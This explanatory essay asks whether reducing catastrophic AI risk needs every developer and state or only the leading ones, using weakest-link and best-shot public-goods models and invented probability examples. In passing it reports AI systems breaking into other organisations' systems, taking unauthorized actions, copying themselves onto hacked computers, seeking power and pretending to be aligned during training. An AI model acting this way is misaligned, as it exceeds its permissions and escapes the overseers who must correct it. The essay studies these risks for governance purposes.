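# Does correcting AI risk require every developer and country, or only the leading ones?

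## What the question asks and which actors it concerns

Many researchers, and several of the companies building advanced artificial intelligence, think it could cause a catastrophe. Most plans for preventing one depend on somebody noticing the danger and stopping it in time. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, while a larger number of companies and governments can build or run somewhat less capable ones. People who work on AI safety (making such systems behave as intended) and AI governance (the laws and institutions around them) disagree about whether all of these actors have to behave well or only the leading ones. The answer affects how many countries a treaty would need and what one cautious company achieves by holding back.

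On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had planned to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wants to address safety and security concerns first. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable models.

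Other developers continued to release models. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. In the same month Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's help. Days after Anthropic's announcement, another Chinese company, MiniMax, unveiled M4, a model that runs on Chinese-made chips. MiniMax plans to publish M4's weights too, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips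 as domestic computing advances*.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He adds that the group's model probably understates the effect a little. Waiting can also give a developer time to improve safety. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computing systems that protect its weights against theft. If the protection works, it also keeps a dangerous model out of other people's hands. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. It says that nobody outside the company can check the old starting date or the new one, and that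 Anthropic released updated models only weeks before the announcement.

Even if the delay is real and makes Anthropic's next model much safer, it doesn't directly change Google's models or the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro already on other people's machines. The share of the total risk it removes depends on how much of that risk came from Anthropic and on whether anybody could stop a dangerous system from elsewhere.

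### Catastrophe and correction

One worry concerns misaligned systems, which pursue objectives their makers did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that a capable misaligned system, able to plan and to understand its own situation, would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. If such attempts succeeded on a large enough scale, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. Carlsmith allows that many separate systems could together cause a catastrophe that none of them would have caused alone.

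The other worry is misuse, where people deliberately use a capable system to cause mass harm. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive lists both loss of control over AI systems and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism (Amodei, 2026). No AI system has yet caused harm on the scale these arguments describe, and the likelihood of either outcome is disputed.

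Because there are no past cases to count, people who estimate the risk often decompose the probability of catastrophe into premises, estimate each one assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply. Carlsmith's argument has six premises. In a made-up example with two, a 40 percent chance that AI systems will seek power on a dangerous scale and a 25 percent chance that people will then fail to stop them give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The second is the correction premise, and its probability depends heavily on who must do the stopping. A 25 percent estimate of failure by the staff of three companies would mean something quite different if it covered every government and every owner of a large computer.

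The term "correction" comes from Carlsmith, who uses it for cases where an AI system starts to gain power in a way that nobody intended, and people notice and prevent it. In his easy case, a laboratory notices that its system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts the system down. In his hard case, the system has already hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. A single developer may have built the system in either case, but its staff can handle the first case alone, while the second requires help from many people outside the laboratory, some of whom do not know that their computers are involved.

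Carlsmith also expects correction to spread. After a bad enough incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign agreements. He cites the retreat from nuclear power after well-known accidents as a rough precedent. But he does not rely on this happening, and he thinks a time may come when nearly every cautious developer knows that the existing systems are prone to seek power, while less cautious developers keep using them.

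His definition begins with a system that is already misbehaving. The term extends fairly easily to misuse and reckless development, which call for the same two steps. Correction here means noticing dangerous AI behaviour or development and stopping it before it becomes a catastrophe, by technical, corporate, legal or international means. Anthropic's delay is correction only in this wider sense, since Lotz reported that the company says no security incident prompted it.

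### Five kinds of actor

An uncorrected actor is a developer, state or user that can build or run a dangerous system and that correction has not reached. The candidates can be sorted into five overlapping kinds, and correction has to change something different in each.

The leading developers are the companies whose best models are at or close to the highest capability yet reached, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company counts as leading however cautious it is. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from all three companies, and from Meta, broke into other organisations' systems, mostly during testing. Correcting the risk from leading developers has to change their internal decisions, such as when to train, how to seal off a test, and whether to use a new model internally before any outsider has examined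 it. Companies can make and reverse such decisions quickly. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI tied a wider effort on safeguards partly to that incident in its statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused some work after incidents of its own, and had resumed most of it by the time Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

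Close followers reach similar capabilities after a delay. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked third for overall intelligence in Artificial Analysis's tests, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. A law written for today's leaders may not cover a follower until it has caught up. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei now proposes legislation that would cover only frontier companies, combined with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Correcting AI risk therefore means bringing domestic followers under the rules before their models become dangerous, and either reaching agreements with the governments of foreign followers or restricting those followers' access to hardware. MiniMax's figures for M4 on Huawei chips suggest that hardware restrictions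 may become less effective, but the figures come from the company itself and concern running a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

People can use and modify open-weight models without a laboratory, because the trained parameters are public and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Xinhua put total downloads of Chinese open-weight language models at more than 10 billion, though this is not a count of users. Hardware can also limit who runs the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a copy takes up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. Plenty of the use is benign. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) describes a Singaporean project that built a model for South-East Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Because a publisher cannot recall the copies, correction has to happen either before release, through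 the decision to publish or safeguards that survive modification, or afterwards, through action on hardware and the defences of whatever a misuser would attack.

Military and intelligence programmes may work in secret and under their own rules, so civilian laws and company safety policies may not apply to them. Their tolerance for danger may also differ. Carlsmith thinks some actors in a military conflict might knowingly accept a real risk of their own destruction. Correcting these programmes would require changes to orders, budgets and doctrine, and rival states would want a way to verify those changes.

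Countries with weak or no AI rules matter even if they build no AI themselves, because developers, data centres and users can operate there free of obligations that bind them elsewhere. Correction would require new laws and officials able to enforce them or, failing that, foreign suppliers who withhold chips and computing services. Large or rich countries can also fit this description. In the United States, as Lotz noted, the individual states have so far led AI regulation while the federal government debates whether to override them, and no law required Anthropic's delay.

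### Two views of what is enough

On one view, a single failure anywhere is enough to cause catastrophe. According to an introductory text by AI Safety Fundamentals, a course programme, harmful decisions by a minority of influential decision-makers, perhaps by one actor with good intentions, may suffice. A developer may misjudge its own system. It may also expect the winner to take everything, while it bears only a small fraction of the risk it imposes on the rest of the world. If it expects a rival to deploy something unsafe, it has a reason to deploy first, even if it understands the dangers. The number of developers under these pressures grows because capabilities spread quickly and the methods for making them safe may arrive late.

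Many careful developers do not offset the risk from one careless developer. Carlsmith similarly observes that having more actors makes it more likely that some will be overconfident or reckless. But he adds that if safe systems turn out to be easy to build, everyone's systems will tend to be safe, and the number of developers will matter much less.

The rival view is that the leaders' conduct and defences determine the outcome. The leaders reach each dangerous capability first, so for a time only their mistakes can be catastrophic. Their safety practices also spread through what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a company's practices because recruits, and sometimes customers, start to ask for them. When followers catch up with an earlier generation of models, the leaders will have stronger ones, which Amodei counts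 among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously.

On this view, a careless company in tenth place is a serious problem, but the leaders can contain it by stopping less cautious actors from deploying dangerous systems, or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith lends this view some support, since he expects the future world to have much better ways, some of them based on AI, to detect and resist misbehaving AI than the world had in 2021.

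Few people hold either view in its pure form. Diario TI reported that Amodei rejects self-regulation as a complete answer because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He applies this single-failure reasoning to companies under one government, but for China he looks to a mixture of export controls and talks. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. Both agree that one bad actor could do great harm, but they disagree about how much time safety needs and how much of it a lead can provide.

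### Three questions that people run together

People debating this issue often conflate the questions of who can cause a catastrophe, who must be restrained, and who can protect the others. Answering one of these questions does not settle the rest.

Whether an actor can cause a catastrophe depends on its AI capabilities, so even actors who mean well can cause one. The leaders are the first to have this ability, and unless something intervenes, more actors will gain it as followers catch up and model weights spread.

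The actors who must be restrained can be far fewer than those who could cause a catastrophe, or can be different actors. If Moonshot withheld a dangerous model, nobody would need to restrain the people who would have downloaded it. Export controls restrain chip sellers, who need not build AI models themselves. So even if a hundred actors could each cause a catastrophe, preventing one may not require all hundred to sign a treaty. Restraining only the leaders may also not be enough next year, even if only they could cause a catastrophe today.

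Restraint may also be worthwhile only if it is mutual. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an open-ended pause if every developer and state that matters joined it. His answer would show whether he objects to pausing itself or only to a pause that some of them would not join.

Few actors have the capability, the willingness and the access to vulnerable systems or people that protecting others requires. The Free Press Journal reported that Google plans to give a version of Neon for cybersecurity work to "trusted defenders". A programme like that can help people who have no advanced AI, because a defender who finds a flaw in widely used software can have it repaired for every user. It would do little against an engineered disease, so the claim that the leaders can protect everyone has to be assessed separately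 for each kind of attack.

Protection also conflicts with restraint, because a leader that stopped all work would eventually have weaker tools than the actors it meant to guard against. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland would accept some of that risk. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to press China for a deal. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

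## When the worst effort decides the outcome and when the best one does

How the efforts of separate actors combine determines whether a single failure is enough to cause catastrophe or the leaders' conduct decides the outcome. Economists study this in the theory of public goods. A public good is something everyone can enjoy, whether or not they helped pay for it, without leaving less for anyone else. A sea wall around a town is one example, and a low risk of AI catastrophe is another.

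For a long time economists assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what individuals put in. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this assumption with two alternatives. Each is an aggregation rule, a function that turns many actors' separate efforts into the level that everyone gets. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n actors and X is the level that everyone gets, the three rules are:

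- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so the lowest individual effort sets the level for all.
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so the highest individual effort sets the level for all.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a circular island whose residents each build part of a dike. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells this example, in which the lowest part of the dike determines how safe every islander is. For the best-shot rule, Hirshleifer imagined several anti-missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming nuclear missile. A single hit saves everyone, so the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

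Suppose four AI developers make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, where 1 is the maximum possible. The table shows the result for everyone under each rule and how it changes when one developer behaves differently.

| Efforts | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The careless developer improves to 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One leader improves to 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
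| One leader drops to 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The columns use different scales, so values are comparable only within a column. Under the weakest-link rule, a leader's extra effort doesn't change the outcome while the fourth developer stays at 0.1. Under the best-shot rule, the fourth developer doesn't affect the outcome, and one leader can stop without harm as long as the other continues.

Few real goods follow the two extreme rules exactly. Arce and Sandler think milder versions are more common among international problems. With a weaker-link good, raising the smallest contribution adds the most benefit, but raising the others also helps. In their numerical example, one country contributes one unit, another contributes nothing, and each gets a benefit of 2. A second unit from the country already contributing raises each country's benefit to 3, while a first unit from the other raises it to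 4. With a better-shot good, extra effort adds the most benefit when it comes from whoever is already doing the most. Their example is the polio vaccine, where Salk's and Sabin's versions were both useful, although one was presumably better.

A good may also have a threshold, below which effort achieves nothing. If the four developers' efforts must total 2.5, they succeed despite the careless one, but if each must reach 0.5, the careless one makes them all fail.

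### What each rule predicts about free riding

A free rider enjoys a public good but leaves others to provide it. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian worked out how much free riding to expect under each rule, using computer systems whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. In his model, each unit of effort costs actor i an amount cᵢ, and the actor receives a value vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works rises with the combined effort F, but each extra unit adds less. Each actor therefore chooses the effort xᵢ that maximises P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

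As a hypothetical example, suppose P = 1 − e^(−F) and each unit of effort lowers an actor's own payoff by 1. An actor working alone then stops once the probability of success reaches 1 − 1/vᵢ. Three actors who value success at 20, 10 and 2 would stop at 95, 90 and 50 percent.

Under summation, only the first actor makes any effort, and reliability ends up at 95 percent. The other two free-ride because the system is already more reliable than they would choose to make it. Varian gets the same result for the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so reliability cannot rise above 50 percent, the level at which the least interested actor stops. It can also be lower, because an actor who expects the others to do little has no reason to do more.

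If the three instead chose their efforts together to maximise their joint payoff, they would aim for about 97 percent under summation and 91 percent under the weakest-link rule. Acting separately lowers these figures by about 2 and 41 percentage points, respectively.

Hirshleifer was more optimistic about weakest links. He argued that, compared with summation, too little effort is less of a problem under the weakest-link rule and more of a problem under the best-shot rule. When the weakest link decides the outcome, nobody can rely on a neighbour's dike, so everyone has a reason to build. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

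The two conclusions differ because Hirshleifer's depends on the actors being alike. If all three actors in the example value success at 10, each is willing to go to 90 percent under the weakest-link rule, which is also the best level for the group. Developers and states disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and expect different gains from moving fast, so the unequal example seems the better guide to AI.

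Varian also shows that when actors have different costs of effort, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under summation, since one is more likely to have a low cost. It makes the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, since one is more likely to have a very high cost.

Even a small departure from the strict weakest-link rule can bring free riding back. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link games, where the returns to effort fall quickly, the only stable outcomes have one country contributing a single unit and the other contributing nothing. Both countries would be better off if each contributed two units.

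The order in which people act can also matter. Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that self-interested actors reach the best of the possible stable outcomes when they move in turn and can see each other's moves. Under summation, moving in turn can make the outcome worse, because whoever goes first can contribute nothing and leave the work to the next. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, an experiment based on his model, found lower total contributions when people moved in turn, as predicted. But going first brought no advantage, because some later players punished a stingy first mover by giving less than their own interest required.

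### What happens in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute under each of the three rules. When players chose one after the other, the results strongly confirmed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Players who chose at the same time, by sealed bid, made only partial progress towards the efficient outcome.

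These games had two players, and later work suggests that coordination is easier in pairs than in larger groups. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) reports that groups of more than three usually fail to coordinate, and their contributions quickly fall to the minimum. In its game, each of four players picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k, where k is the player's own number and m is the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.3. If one player picks 1 instead, that player still earns 0.7 but the other three earn only 0.1, so picking 7 requires a good deal of trust.

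Cartwright and colleagues then let one player choose first, in public. Some groups did well because the leader picked a high number and the others followed, but most groups remained inefficient. Cartwright and colleagues attribute this more to the leaders than to the followers. A developer that visibly slows down resembles the player who goes first, although its rivals, unlike the followers in this game, may gain from not following.

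A more recent experiment added uncertainty about how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every member lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. In the weakest-link groups, each member had to contribute at least 15 tokens, or an unknown number between 10 and 20. In the summation groups, the total had to reach 150, or an unknown number between 100 and 200. Members exchanged non-binding pledges before contributing.

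With a known threshold, 90 percent of the weakest-link groups succeeded, compared with 60 percent of the summation groups. With an unknown threshold, the average chance of success was 15 percent under the weakest-link rule and 50 percent under summation. Even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the weakest-link groups' chance of success to 46 percent. Average contributions hardly changed, and a few people caused the damage. In the weakest-link groups with the wide range, only 5 percent of the students contributed nothing, yet four of the ten groups were certain to fail.

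The pledges helped considerably. Without them, only 30 percent of weakest-link groups reached a known threshold, and the average chance of reaching an unknown one was 2 percent.

Nobody knows how careful a developer has to be with a system more capable than any that exists, so the uncertain version looks more like the AI case. The experiment is still a weak basis for predicting what states will do, because it had at most ten groups in each condition and the students met once, whereas governments can negotiate for years and inspect each other. The summation results are also less reliable than the weakest-link ones. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty cut success under summation from 80 percent to 7 percent, and Carlsson and colleagues could not fully explain why their own results differed.

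### Sorting the parts of AI safety

No single rule fits AI safety, because it includes several goods that depend on effort in different ways. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, makes this point with an example for each rule: common standards for assessing safety (summation), basic safety and monitoring in every jurisdiction (weakest-link), and research breakthroughs (best-shot).

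Discovering a safety technique fits the best-shot rule well. If one research group finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is concealing its objectives, no other group has to find one, and ten failed methods would not do the same job. The better-shot rule may be more accurate, since a second method can catch what the first one misses. But the discovery makes other developers' systems safer only if the group shares it and they use it.

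Adopting the technique follows the weakest-link rule if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Nine developers who use it can't make up for a tenth who doesn't. But if defenders can contain the tenth developer's system, each new adopter removes one source of danger, and adoption looks more like summation. People who think every developer must adopt the technique and people who think the leading ones are enough disagree mostly about whether defenders can contain such a system.

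Withholding dangerous weights comes closest to a pure weakest-link good. If five developers have models with the same dangerous capability and one publishes its weights, the other four can no longer keep the capability out of circulation by withholding theirs. Theft has the same effect, so each developer's computer security matters as well as its intentions. Kovenock and Roberson describe a government's defence against terrorism in similar terms, citing an IRA statement, issued after a failed assassination, that the attackers needed to be lucky only once. A thief likewise has to get past only the weakest of the five developers' security teams. Only developers whose models have the capability count as links, so there are few links when a capability is new and more as other developers catch up.

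Patching software combines several rules. Finding a flaw is a best-shot task, because one person can find it and report it to the program's maintainers. Installing the fix is partly summation, since each updated computer leaves an attacker one fewer to use. Within an organisation, however, one unpatched machine may let an attacker into the whole network. Arce and Sandler classify protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good, which seems right for networks whose users can infect one another.

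Detecting a rogue system is often a best-shot task, because one observer who notices it can warn everyone. Arce and Sandler similarly place atmospheric monitoring and treaty verification among better-shot goods, but Blomquist and colleagues put monitoring under the weakest-link rule. Either can be right, depending on where the evidence is. A system that attacks computers in many countries leaves traces that any competent security team could find, while one that misbehaves inside a closed data centre may be visible only to its owner. Correction also requires more than detection. In Carlsmith's hard case of a system that has copied itself widely, one laboratory could raise the alarm but could not remove all the copies.

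### A technique that costs performance

Some safety techniques would make a model slower, more expensive or less useful. For these techniques, the weakest-link rule can still describe how adoption produces safety, but its hopeful prediction about free riding may be wrong.

Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook game that shows the difference. Two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 if both do. Each therefore earns 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a player who contributes alone loses 1. Each player has a reason to contribute if they expect the other to.

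Now suppose that the players are two AI companies, and that if only one adopts the technique, the other takes customers worth 1.5 from it. Even if its rival is certain to adopt, a company earns 1.5 by skipping and only 1 by adopting. If the rival skips, adopting is an even worse choice. Both companies therefore skip and earn nothing, although each would have earned 1 if both had adopted. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar problem between states, each of which may hesitate to invest in safety for fear that its competitors will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

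A penalty can restore the incentive to match. In this example, any fine above 0.5 for skipping is enough if each company expects the other to adopt. In Varian's analysis of liability, making whoever causes a failure pay for it doesn't generally produce the right effort under the weakest-link rule. This suggests that a court or regulator has to set a standard of care and penalize only those who fall below it, which also gives everyone a level to aim for. With AI, somebody must therefore be able to define the standard and check whether each company has met it.

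### A defence that protects only its owner

Brooks has an objection to Hirshleifer's island example that also applies to AI. A resident who wants more protection than the neighbours will pay for can build a dike around their own land. That land stays dry even if the neighbours do nothing and theirs floods, so the lowest dike no longer determines how well everyone is protected.

In Brooks's example, two people each own half of a square island. One encloses their half with three side-lengths of wall, including one down the middle. The other then needs only two, because the middle wall protects both halves. Together they build five side-lengths, when a shared sea wall would have taken four. Private protection works, but it costs more. Brooks adds that if they rely on a shared sea wall, the weakest-link rule returns, because raising the wall on one side doesn't stop water from coming over the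 other.

A hospital that keeps its patient records on an isolated network is much like the first resident. An AI-assisted attack on a careless company elsewhere doesn't endanger the records, and the hospital's defence does little for anyone who lacks one. More people are protected as more institutions pay for protection, and an attack on one careless institution doesn't endanger the rest. This counts against applying the weakest-link rule to every kind of AI harm.

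How widely the argument applies depends on which harms private defences can keep out. An isolated network still needs electricity, and it offers no protection against an engineered disease. A permanent loss of human control over AI would leave nowhere safe for private defences to protect. They also mainly help those who can afford them, so they can reduce the average risk while leaving many people as exposed as before.

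### Whether leading states could supply safety alone

The economist Mancur Olson called a group privileged if it had the resources and the incentive to provide a public good even when most of the beneficiaries contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may act as a privileged group on AI safety. A great power might, for example, set and enforce standards mainly to protect itself and its technological lead, and make other countries safer in the process. They caution that great powers acting separately may provoke each other into racing and undo some of the good they provide.

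The suggestion is most convincing for the parts of safety where the best effort decides the outcome. A rich state can pay for research into safety techniques, or for a centre that looks for rogue systems, without waiting for anyone else. Where the worst effort decides the outcome, it can't secure safety just by being more careful at home.

An actor that cares more about success may, however, be able to pay the weakest link to do better. In the example with three actors, raising reliability from 50 to 90 percent is worth 8 to the actor who values success at 20, and its extra effort costs about 1.6. The least interested actor would also have to spend about 1.6 but would gain only 0.8, so it refuses. A payment of slightly more than 0.8 would change its mind, and the first actor could easily afford that. A leading state could similarly pay for a small country's inspectors or give it free safety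 tools. Paying a rival to cooperate would be much harder if the rival expected AI to bring it military superiority, or if nobody could verify that it had kept the agreement.

Sharing safety tools is also awkward because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, safety research and capability research overlap. A method for understanding a model's internals may help its developer both control the model and build a stronger one. A state may therefore keep the method from its rivals, even though their safety affects its own. Blomquist and colleagues think some things, such as procedures for testing models and responding to incidents, are easier to separate from capabilities and are therefore better candidates for sharing.

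Calling safety a global public good can also spread responsibility too thinly. People can now reasonably hold the leading companies and states responsible because they build the most capable systems. Blomquist and colleagues worry that these companies and states would face less pressure if everyone shared the duty. Companies might also spend less on safety research if others expected them to give away the results.

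Poorer countries may have a different objection, that safety requirements are a barrier to their development imposed by countries that already have advanced AI. Some poorer countries saw emissions limits in a similar way during climate negotiations. Paying for a country's inspectors would reduce the cost of complying, but it would not give that country a say in the rules.

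## Calculating the chance that one uncorrected actor is enough

The aggregation rules compare levels of effort, but anyone deciding what to do about AI usually wants a probability. A government might ask, for example, how much a treaty with four companies would lower the risk of catastrophe. To answer, it needs two numbers for every actor that could cause one:

- uᵢ is the chance that actor i stays uncorrected and deploys a system capable of catastrophe within some period, such as ten years.
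- cᵢ is the chance that nobody contains the system if this happens.

Multiplying the two gives uᵢcᵢ, the chance that actor i causes a catastrophe, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − uᵢcᵢ. Suppose the actors' failures are independent, which means that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that no actor causes a catastrophe is then the product of all these terms, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance P that at least one actor does:

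P = 1 − (1 − u₁c₁) × (1 − u₂c₂) × … × (1 − uₙcₙ)

Mathematicians shorten this to P = 1 − ∏(1 − uᵢcᵢ).

People who think a single failure anywhere is enough set c near 1 for every actor, because they expect that nobody will stop a dangerous system once it is released. People who think the leaders can protect everyone set c near 0 for the followers, so the followers' terms equal 1 and drop out of the product, however many followers there are.

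### An invented example

Suppose there are five leading developers and twenty followers, and each has a 2 percent chance of deploying a catastrophic system within ten years. These numbers are invented. If nobody can contain such a system, the five leaders alone create a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.98⁵). Adding the twenty followers raises it to 39.7 percent (1 − 0.98²⁵), even though each actor's chance is still 2 percent.

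If the leaders become ten times as careful, so that each has a 0.2 percent chance of failing, the total falls only to 33.9 percent. If defenders also learn to contain nine in ten follower failures, it falls to 4.9 percent. If defenders contain those failures but the leaders don't become more careful, it falls to 13.2 percent.

If defenders can contain every follower failure, the total risk starts at 9.6 percent and falls to 1.0 percent when the leaders become ten times as careful. The leaders' extra care then removes about nine tenths of the risk, compared with only about a seventh if nobody can contain those failures.

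The formula also gives the number of actors that have to improve. A sufficient coalition is the smallest set of actors whose correction brings the total risk below a stated level, here 10 percent. If correction makes an actor ten times as careful and containment is impossible, the coalition needs 22 of the 25 actors. If defenders can contain nine in ten follower failures, correcting two of the leaders is enough.

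Even when c is 1, the formula is milder than the strict weakest-link rule, because the leaders' extra care still lowers the risk a little. When all the chances are small, P is close to the sum of the uᵢcᵢ, so it makes sense to start with the actors who contribute most to that sum. These are not necessarily the least careful actors, because a reckless company whose systems are easy to contain may contribute less than a careful company whose systems nobody could stop.

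Some of the policies that AI Safety Fundamentals lists reduce the number of actors, such as mergers, joint research projects, and slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Others reduce u, such as penalties for reckless deployment and better information about the risks. The number of actors can also affect u. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a coordinated pause becomes harder as more actors become capable of frontier development, so a new developer may increase the danger from existing ones.

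### When the actors fail for the same reason

Developers read the same research and train similar models in similar ways, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that alignment, getting a system to pursue the objectives its makers intend, is hard. Each actor has a 20 percent chance of failing if it is hard and no chance of failing if it isn't. Each actor's average chance of failing is still 2 percent, but without containment the total risk is about 10 percent with 25 actors and 6.7 percent with five.

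The twenty followers add about 3 percentage points to the risk here, compared with 30 when failures are independent. If alignment is hard, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the five leaders fails, so the followers can add little to the risk. If alignment is easy, neither the leaders nor the followers cause harm. The total risk therefore cannot exceed 10 percent, the chance that alignment is hard, however many actors there are.

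The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the invented example under both assumptions. In the right-hand column, leaders who are ten times as careful have a 2 percent chance of failing when alignment is hard.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five leaders, no followers | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| Five leaders and twenty followers | 39.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with leaders ten times as careful | 33.9% | 9.9% |
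| The same, with nine in ten follower failures contained | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Both improvements | 4.9% | 4.0% |

A shared cause makes the number of actors matter less, but correcting only the leaders still isn't enough. The leaders' extra care lowers the shared-cause risk by only 0.1 percentage points, because if alignment is hard, one of the twenty followers will almost certainly fail anyway. The leaders could reduce the risk far more by finding a technique that works even when alignment is hard and persuading the followers to use it. A 50 percent chance of doing both would halve the risk to 5 percent.

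Some evidence suggests that failures would have shared causes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. The cheap techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. One such technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Techniques with fewer weaknesses tended to cost more or produce less capable models, so competing companies have a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it compares techniques rather than companies. But companies that rely on the same techniques will probably fail under the same conditions.

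Other failures are less likely to share a cause. A theft of model weights, a badly sealed test or an individual's decision to build a weapon depends more on local circumstances. The number of actors therefore probably matters more for misuse than for misalignment.

Shared causes also make backup protections less reliable. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time, where any one working is enough to prevent a disaster. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if their failures always coincide.

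Containment is a backup of this kind. Suppose defenders rely on AI systems that fail exactly when alignment is hard. Their defences would work in nine futures out of ten, but those are the futures in which no developer's system fails. In the tenth, c is 1. The total risk is then 9.9 percent even with careful leaders, rather than the 4.0 percent in the table.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how such overlaps could arise when AI agents do safety research. Agents with the same weights, training data or reward model can all make the same mistake, and human reviewers may share a blind spot that hides it. Correlations also complicate Carlsmith's risk estimate. Choosing low estimates for all his premises gives a risk of about 1 percent, while choosing high ones gives about 40 percent. Sampling from a range for each premise narrows this spread, but he notes that it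 misses some of the correlations between premises.

### Actors who arrive later

A 2 percent chance over ten years is roughly 0.2 percent a year. The yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet is called a hazard. Suppose again that failures are independent and there is no containment, but the twenty followers gain the dangerous capability five years after the leaders. Each follower is then dangerous for half of the ten years, and the total risk falls from 39.7 to 26.1 percent. Over twenty years, the same delay lowers it only from 63.6 to 55.4 percent.

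A delay helps more if people use it to make AI safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a hazard that falls as safety knowledge accumulates. With the values Gan chose, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If the late followers' hazard in the invented example were cut to the same fraction, the ten-year total would fall from 26.1 percent to about 16 percent. But Gan fitted the value to another group's judgement about how much safety rules would help, and followers benefit from safety research only if they can get it and choose to use it.

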